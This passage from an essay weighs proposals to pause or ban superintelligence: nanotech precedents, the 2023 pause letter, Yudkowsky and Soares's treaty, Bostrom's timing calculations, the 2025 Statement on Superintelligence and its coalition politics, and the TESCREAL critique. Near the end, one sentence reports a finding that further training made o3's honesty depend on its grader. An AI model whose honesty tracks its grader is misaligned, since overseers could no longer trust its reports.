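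This was a workable way to end a halt, but the group also wanted to stop molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical construction of objects atom by atom. According to Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, the group's report said that such work should not proceed even in the laboratory without "broad societal understanding and assessment". That condition is much harder to satisfy than a requirement that laboratories install filters, because nobody can say when a society has understood enough. Reason also complained that the group's director wanted to delay inventions that he himself thought might end hunger and disease.

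Scientists responded very differently to the two demands. In the Taipei Times (2003), Kevin Ausman of Rice University credited the group with being the first outside science to raise the issue of nanomaterial toxicity, but regretted that it mixed this issue with what he considered science fiction.

Governments did not impose the moratorium. In 2004 the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, reporting to the British government, found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. But they recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and that the government prohibit releasing free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater. They also wanted a full safety assessment before companies sold products containing manufactured nanoparticles, which Corporate Watch (2004) regarded as effectively a moratorium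 on new consumer products. The ETC Group claimed vindication in its *UK Report* (2004), and on toxicity it had a good case.

Regulators then dealt with the problem mostly through ordinary chemicals law. OSHwiki, the European Union's online guide to workplace safety, tells employers to manage nanomaterials like other hazardous chemicals and to be especially cautious where exposure limits are missing. Since 2013 the EU has required cosmetics companies to label nano-sized ingredients. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because its experts could not rule out damage to DNA, though sunscreens still contain it.

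The world seems to have managed without the moratorium that the ETC Group claimed was the only responsible option. That counts against the group's claim, but it is weak evidence about AI, because nanoparticles harm people gradually and in particular places, so regulators could identify the dangerous uses and restrict them.

Timing probably mattered as well. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is under a de facto moratorium through the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, according to a report by the ETC Group and others described by Common Dreams (2017). Hardly anyone was selling geoengineering when governments agreed to the moratorium, whereas more than 140 companies were making nanoparticles in 2003. No one is buying superintelligence yet, but the companies trying to build it already have many customers.

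### From the pause letter to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter put the burden of proof on developers, who were to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Besides the loss of control, it cited propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, concerns that many neo-Luddites could have endorsed.

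The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but did not explain how they would verify it. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The laboratories did not pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

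Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. In his essay for Time, quoted in Human Progress, he wanted governments to track every advanced AI chip sold. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He reasoned that some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence. Sunstein's objection applies strongly here, since the precaution could itself kill hundreds of millions of people.

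Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want a treaty that gathers the most advanced chips into places that an international authority can monitor. As a cautious threshold, they suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods, since these would let people do more with fewer chips. Only a handful of factories can make such chips, which would greatly help inspectors. If a country kept building a forbidden data centre despite warnings, the other parties would have to be ready to destroy it.

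Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need the precautionary principle to make their case. Someone who is nearly certain that a machine will kill everyone has an ordinary reason not to build it, and does not have to decide how to treat unproved harms. But they have to defend a confident forecast, whereas the signatories of the 2023 letter could ask for a pause while admitting that they did not know what would happen. Readers who put the risk at 5% will need a different argument for such a drastic treaty.

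Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty's duration is unlimited, although Yudkowsky and Soares apparently want people to build superintelligence eventually. One route they suggest is genetically engineering exceptionally brilliant people who could solve the problem. Leon Kass could have accepted the treaty, but he would have been appalled by the use of genetic engineering to end it.

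No government has adopted the treaty, and the companies have continued to train more powerful models. A non-binding public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres until there are strong national safeguards. The bill would apply only in the US, and companies could keep training models in existing data centres.

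Bostrom lists many ways a halt could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armies and move the work into secret programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous when the pause ended. He also worries that a temporary halt would become permanent, because officials could postpone a launch again and again. As a more modest alternative, he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

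### One percentage point and ten million years

Even a halt that works as planned delays whatever good the technology would have done. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate this loss by supposing that people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about ten trillion stars, with ten billion people around each. Every second of delay would then lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

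This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years and that each year would be equally good. A delay of D years loses D/1,000,000,000 of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about 1/100 of its value. The two are equal when

D = 1,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 10,000,000 years

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years in technological development. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to AI would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

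The calculation supports a halt only if the halt makes extinction less likely. If a halt shifted the work to less careful people and raised the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point, the same calculation would be a reason not to halt. It also rests on the assumption that it is bad for possible people never to exist. Many philosophers disagree, on the grounds that someone who is never born does not miss anything.

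Bostrom also wrote in 2003 that if only people who already exist matter, speed becomes more important, because some of them may die before the benefits arrive.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's paper of 2026 works out this second view in detail. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that death rate the average person would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

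(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The 1,400 years does much of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if research makes the launch safer every year. His answer is

waiting time = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

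Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the fraction is 1 or less, the formula recommends launching at once. It gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
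| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, launching is always the better choice under the formula once the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them. That loss is also about two points, so waiting no longer brings a net benefit.

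Even with Bostrom's refinements, such as giving less weight to years in the distant future, most of the recommended waits remain short. He thinks a pause is most useful after developers have the system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and stresses that he has left out other important considerations, including future generations. Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

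Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. But a patient chooses surgery for herself, and if she dies, her children live on. Launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including people who had refused. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Even if the risk is worth taking on average, that does not entitle anyone to take it on behalf of the rest.

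The surgery comparison also presents superintelligence as a rescue rather than an improvement, and a rescue is the only kind of gamble Jonas allowed. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies", Bostrom writes. That is true of each person now alive, but humanity has always outlived its members. Someone who thinks that human extinction would be worse than eight billion separate deaths therefore has no reason to accept the 19%.

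### Why a neo-Luddite rejects both sums

Bostrom's 2003 calculation favours caution, but neo-Luddites cannot use it to support their case, because in it a halt has value only if it makes a galactic civilisation more likely. If people gave up advanced technology for good and lived contentedly in villages for another million years, Chellis Glendinning would have called that a success. Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never fulfil its potential.

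The 2026 calculation allows for differences in quality of life, so a critic could try to include the neo-Luddite objection in it. If life after superintelligence were only half as good as life now, the acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 94%. To bring it down to zero, the critic would have to claim that the new life was only a thirty-fifth as good, because there would be 35 times as much of it.

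A neo-Luddite objects to multiplying years by quality of life. A farmer may value her land partly because her grandparents worked it and her children will take it over. Thirty-five times as many years on the land would not give her 35 times as much of that value, and her children might never take over the farm. Because the calculation counts only years and their average quality, it leaves out Wendell Berry's rule that a new tool should not disrupt anything good that already exists.

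Bostrom suspects that people think seventy or eighty years are enough mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. They clearly wanted to go on living, but nobody had asked them whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

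Refusing to count the deaths a halt might cause does not prevent them. A neo-Luddite who gives her child antibiotics already thinks some technology is worth having for the years it adds. She can reply that antibiotics only let the child live an ordinary human life, whereas curing ageing would abolish that kind of life. But a woman dying of cancer at fifty also wants only an ordinary life, and a long halt might delay her cure too.

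## The American right and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Some signatories wanted a halt to give researchers time to solve alignment, while others wanted one to protect human nature, two aims that would look the same in practice at first. Several of the signatories worried about human nature came from the American right, where a movement against transhumanism already had its own books and manifestos.

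Joe Allen made the case at greatest length in *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). Allen studied cognitive science and human evolution in relation to religion at Boston University, and toured as an arena rigger for rock bands and cage fights. According to notes for an interview on Podbean, he is the "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast, War Room. Bannon, who advised Donald Trump in his first term, wrote the book's foreword.

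Two shorter documents followed in 2025. In January, First Things published *A Future for the Family*, in which five conservative writers and policy experts set out ten principles for technology. Its signatories include the governor of Utah and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. In May, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts under the title *Christianity in the Age of AI*.

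### Religious reasons

Allen defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", in a passage quoted by the digital library Hoopla. He thinks the merger has already begun, with billions of people using smartphones, and will continue with brains wired to AI systems. By this definition, anyone who regularly checks a phone is taking part in transhumanism, whatever they believe and even if they have never heard the word. Allen is right that habits can change people without anyone deciding on the change, though people can put a phone away, which they could not do with an implant.

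According to Hardcover's *Dark Aeon*, Allen's book treats the humanoid robot Sophia as the symbol of a rising "techno-religion", and the robot shares her name with an aeon, a divine being in ancient Gnostic writings, who fell from grace. Gnostics generally thought of the material world as a botched creation from which secret knowledge could free the spirit. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Dark Aeon* says Allen finds a similar wish in transhumanism, together with Lucifer's ambition to become a god. Some transhumanists invite the comparison. When asked whether God exists, Ray Kurzweil once answered, "Not yet." But resemblance to an old heresy is an objection only for people who think the heresy was wrong, and an atheist could accept every parallel and still support transhumanism.

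Moore and Rodriguez are much friendlier to technology. They call themselves pro-science and point out that Christians started the first hospitals and universities in many countries. They write that an intelligence greater than human intelligence raises profound theological questions, but they don't try to answer any. Their most definite religious claim, that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary, is an exaggeration. Adam tends the garden of Eden before the fall, which supports their claim, but in the same story hard toil is a punishment, and many believers have imagined heaven as a rest from it.

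"A Future for the Family" argues from what is natural for human beings and never mentions God. It calls for doctors to heal chronic disease instead of pursuing "radical life extension", and to support women's ability to bear children instead of bypassing it. It also opposes AI sexual companions and sex robots. Better engineering would not resolve these objections. Leon Kass argued in much the same way, and some signatories worked with him on the President's Council on Bioethics, where Robert P. George was a member and Yuval Levin directed the staff.

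### Populist reasons

Bannon's complaint is mainly about who has power. At a Washington rally in September 2026, he said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He has also warned for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. In May he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First that accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Brian Merchant, whose history of the Luddites labour critics admire, could have agreed with most of this.

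"A Future for the Family" applies the same complaint to family life, arguing that armies, bureaucracies and corporations developed present technology for their own purposes, without regard to its effects on families. It calls for a legal right to repair devices, so that households depend less on distant companies, and for smartphones to remain optional for taking part in society. It favours machines that make workers more skilled over machines that replace them. It also argues that the loss of steady jobs damaged marriage among the poor and the working class, an economic argument that labour critics on the left seldom use. Parents seem receptive. The Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of American parents called raising a child amid today's technology "overwhelming".

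Allen distrusts governments as well as companies. Shortform reports that he blames the Covid-19 pandemic for speeding up people's dependence on digital life and the surveillance of their bodies. This distrust is awkward for a movement that wants AI restrained, because only a government is strong enough to restrain the companies. The signatories of the Humans First letter accepted the need for government power, and asked for mandatory testing and for government approval before companies deploy their most powerful models.

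Bannon also distrusts AI companies that ask for regulation. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slowing the development of more powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), Bannon replied that new rules could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and let them shift their financial risks onto the public. He has a point, since a safety report that a giant company can easily afford might ruin a small one. Humans First's approval scheme would have the same problem unless it exempted small firms or models with modest abilities.

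The nationalist part of Bannon's programme is harder to defend. He wants regulation but not a halt to American AI. He would cut China off from American chips and technology and expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies, which he thinks would give Washington time to set up something like the old Atomic Energy Commission. If the plan worked, it would remove the most common argument against slowing down. But NPR cites a study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions years later. Expelling people like them would give China much of the expertise that Bannon wants to deny it. An AI system that escaped its makers would also be just as dangerous if they were American.

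### Reasons borrowed from safety researchers

In the best-known sentence of the evangelical letter, Moore and Rodriguez say they want powerful AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This is not a theological argument in origin, and it exactly matches the position of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. The institute's representatives passed the ministers' letter to journalists, as Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The ministers cite Elon Musk and Sam Altman in support of their warning. Moore nearly repeated the sentence about uncontrollable machines when he signed the Statement in October.

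The ministers' letter adds no independent evidence that advanced AI will be hard to control, because its engineering arguments come from other people. Relying on others for these arguments doesn't make the ministers insincere, since anyone who is not an engineer has to do the same.

The borrowed argument also fits badly with the rest of the letter, in which they told Trump that America must win the AI race and that there is "no alternative". If the race is to build superintelligence, winning it requires building the machine they reject. They may have meant a race to build useful tools, but they did not say so.

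The Humans First letter borrows a different part of the safety case, the concern about misuse. Its signatories fear AI that can help design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and they want officials to treat such systems as seriously as nuclear plants and aircraft. Allen, too, discusses runaway AI. "A Future for the Family" does not discuss superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and none of its complaints depends on AI improving further.

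### The Statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and set two conditions for lifting it:

1. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
2. There must be "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. The institute's own announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, now carries a date in March 2026. It names signatories from an unusually wide range of groups:

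- AI scientists: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell
- other Nobel laureates: among them the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the physicist Frank Wilczek
- national security: Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser
- religion: Moore, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti
- conservative media: Bannon and Glenn Beck
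- business: Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson
- public life and entertainment: the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

The institute later counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### What each condition answers

A safety researcher could be satisfied with the Statement's first condition. At the launch, Russell described the Statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Moore called superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". A proof of safety would address his concern about danger but not his moral objection.

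The second condition addresses a complaint by Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, at the launch that nobody had asked the public. In the preamble, the institute lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control alongside human extinction. Even a perfectly controllable machine could cause economic obsolescence, and the second condition would give some say to people who expected to lose their livelihoods to such a machine.

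Either condition could be met without the other, since the public might want a product that scientists could not vouch for, or reject one that scientists had approved.

Public consent does not resolve a religious objection. Suppose that in 2050 researchers agree that superintelligence would be safe, and 70% of voters approve it in a referendum. A Christian who believes that people must not build a rival to human beings, whom God made in his image, would think those voters were wrong. She could still have signed the Statement honestly in 2025, because signatories agreed that certain conditions must be met before the prohibition ends, not that it must end once they are met. Russell can therefore read the Statement as a safety test, while an opponent of transhumanism can sign it hoping that the prohibition will be permanent.

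### The poll

The institute commissioned a poll to accompany the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and read that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description was fairly balanced, though it included many researchers' belief that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks or months, which could have alarmed some respondents.

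Three figures from the poll became well known:

- 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it was shown to be safe and controllable.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI.
- 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

The 64% combines the 30% who chose "never" with the 34% who chose "only after" confirmation of safety, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute. Nearly half of the majority that the institute cites as support for a conditional ban therefore preferred an unconditional one.

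The institute described the 5% as supporters of the status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone outside the 5%, including people who were undecided and people who wanted development to go through normal business processes. This last group, which together with the 5% made up 16% of the sample, might reasonably think the companies are already following those processes.

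The broad result is still credible, because polls that the institute did not commission had broadly similar results. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That question was not about superintelligence, so it supports the 73% figure better than the 64% figure.

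The public liked several transhumanist aims. Some 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% said the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. As reasons against, 66% accepted possible extinction and the same share accepted loss of control, compared with 61% for the transformation of human society and values. The gap is small, but Allen cannot claim that this majority shares his position. Many of these people seem to want what transhumanists promise but to doubt that superhuman AI would be safe.

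### Objections and replies

Critics complained that the institute had not defined its terms precisely. The Statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement defines it as AI that can outperform them on "most" such tasks. A system that was better than everyone at mathematics, programming and law but bad at running a kitchen might meet the announcement's definition and not the preamble's. The Statement also does not specify which scientists must agree or which country's public must approve.

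Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised Trump's White House on AI, answered that rules on child labour are far easier to apply. Ball is right, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before it is trained. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, recounts the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

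On enforcement, Ball objected that a ban without worldwide agreement would delay superintelligence only slightly, while a ban with worldwide agreement would require a dangerously powerful global authority. Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended establishing that many people share a goal before working out a plan. He also asked why the authority Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Others pointed out that governments already ban dangerous technologies without creating a world government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose one plan for a ban, a treaty that carries the difficulties of inspecting chips and threatening data centres.

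Ball had a better objection to the phrase about safety. He asked how scientists could do the research that would convince them superintelligence is safe if nobody may build it until they agree that it is. Researchers can test weaker systems, but by the safety argument itself, a weak system's good behaviour may not show how a stronger one will behave, so the condition might be impossible to meet. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise for people like Ball.

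thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That would make the condition possible to meet, but somebody would have to decide what level is acceptable. For an opponent of transhumanism, a condition that nobody can meet is no drawback at all.

A third complaint is that the signatories agree only on stopping the development of superintelligence. Soares admitted he would have written a different statement, but did not want to quarrel over small differences with people who shared his main aim. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, welcomed the range of signatories because critics had long dismissed the fear of superintelligence as fringe.

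A coalition can succeed even if its members have different reasons, as long as they agree on what to stop. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, and some left-wing activists joined religious conservatives in asking for a ban. But Congress could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and the United States still has no federal law against human cloning.

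### State laws and a permanent ban

The allies have cooperated best in defending state AI laws. Congress has passed very little on AI, while the states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies would prefer a single national rule, and the administration has tried to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* recounts that 43 faith leaders urged Congress that November not to override the laws through a defence bill. An AI safety non-profit credited such leaders with helping its cause.

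Trump issued an executive order in December anyway. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Republicans were soon fighting one another over an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for popular chatbots that children might use, publish a child protection plan. The bill addressed some of safety researchers' concerns and some of those raised in "A Future for the Family". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it without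 dissent, but that it died in the state Senate after the White House declared its opposition. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons other than the bill.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, could divide family conservatives from their allies in the AI safety campaign. As introduced, it would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so safety campaigners would lose the state laws they care about most. It would leave in place state protections for children, which are the family conservatives' priority. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive, which would remove this reason for the allies to split.

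The Future of Life Institute has also taken up issues that matter to its conservative allies. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. The institute also published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" with conservative and progressive groups, and on 15 September it organised a rally in Washington where Bannon spoke after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The two men agreed about oligarchs but disagreed about China. Sanders wants a treaty with China to pause advanced AI.

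That month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a law against superintelligence. Their ban would be permanent, with neither of the Statement's conditions for lifting it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cover any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A strict judge might find that some models already on sale meet this definition. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it goes much further than Bannon, who supports regulation but not a halt to American AI.

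### The White House's "Super Intelligence"

Another part of the American right wants AI to advance faster. The New Atlantis' *Stop Hacking Humans*, an essay related to "A Future for the Family", describes the coalition that returned Trump to office as an unlikely alliance of pro-family conservatives and techno-optimists. The techno-optimists have mostly prevailed on AI. Shortly before the Statement appeared, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", and the investor Peter Thiel has developed a religious argument against restraint. Trump said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "smart president".

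On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Trump's reason was that the new name better captures the "limitless opportunities" of the technology. The order contains nothing about keeping the technology under control.

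For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This includes programs that suggest films, so under the official American definition the Statement would call for a ban on those programs until scientists agreed that they were safe. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. A philosopher quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* doubts that the public will adopt the new name. If people do adopt it, campaigners will need another word for the machine they want to prohibit.

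The same day, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with them over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Six companies agreed to standards for regulating themselves. In early October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) reports that the force will consult religious organisations among others, which is close to what Moore and Rodriguez had asked for. But Clayton thinks the risks grow when America does not lead in AI, so the force is unlikely to recommend a halt.

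The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Senate at 56 to 44. If Trump vetoed a ban, overriding the veto would take 67 senators, so its supporters would need 11 Republicans even if every Democrat voted with them.

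## The charges that AI safety is transhumanism and that it is Luddism

The opponents of transhumanism who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence counted AI safety researchers as allies. Other critics think those researchers are transhumanists themselves, and that their warnings help the companies racing to build superintelligence. Some Silicon Valley investors accuse the same researchers of Luddism.

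### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) made the first charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her research on racial bias in AI. Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. They blame seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials make up the acronym:

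- transhumanism
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which flourished in the early 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that a machine will improve itself until it far surpasses people
- Cosmism, the hope of colonising space and re-engineering the universe
- Rationalism, a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
- effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with the help of evidence
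- longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they coined the word because listing everyone's affiliations had become unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with a leading effective altruist organisation.

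Gebru calls the utopia and the apocalypse that AGI is said to bring "two sides of the same coin". She traces a pattern in which people warn that AGI could be catastrophic and then fund another attempt to build it. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, whose explicit goal was AGI. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others founded OpenAI to protect humanity from AGI in the wrong hands. Some OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

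The paper also traces the bundle to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Torres distinguishes early eugenicists, who tried to change a population over generations by controlling who had children, from later ones, who hoped to alter people directly through genetic engineering. Transhumanists combined the newer methods with the hope of creating a superior species.

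Gebru and Torres conclude that the old eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. On this view, a researcher who tries to align an AGI is helping to complete it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) develops the charge, arguing that safety researchers' concern with catastrophes has shaped the frameworks leading AI companies use to set out the dangers they guard against, and that the humanity these researchers hope to save does not really include Black people.

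### From building superintelligence to warning about it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were open about their transhumanism. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" counts it as a disaster if humanity survives but never develops into "posthumanity". That is a judgement about what people ought to become, and Torres is right that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom, but argues that they don't apply to newer accounts, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's.

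Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. He complained that 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted superhuman intelligence to end disease, hunger and death. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build it. At first he assumed that a machine much wiser than people would discover what was right and do it. Müller and Cannon have argued roughly the same thing against Häggström. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that his assumption was wrong and that the machine might kill everyone unless somebody worked out how to give it the right goals. AI safety research began partly as a disagreement among transhumanists over whether the machine they hoped for would be friendly.

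Warnings about powerful AI attracted people who wanted to build it. Transformer's *Book Review* calls Yudkowsky's account of AI's potential power "intoxicating" as well as alarming. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

Safety research contributed too. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements about which of two outputs was better. They intended the method as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT from a program that only continued text. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that some safety work has served the race. Other safety work gives companies reasons to slow down. For example, the discovery that further training made o3's honesty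 depend on its grader gives OpenAI a reason to delay a product.

### Eugenics, and who belongs in the bundle

Transhumanism's link with eugenics is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Gebru and Torres draw. The worst eugenicists sterilised or killed people they judged unfit, while transhumanists generally want individuals to choose for themselves. Torres and the President's Council on Bioethics have both doubted that the choice would stay free in practice.

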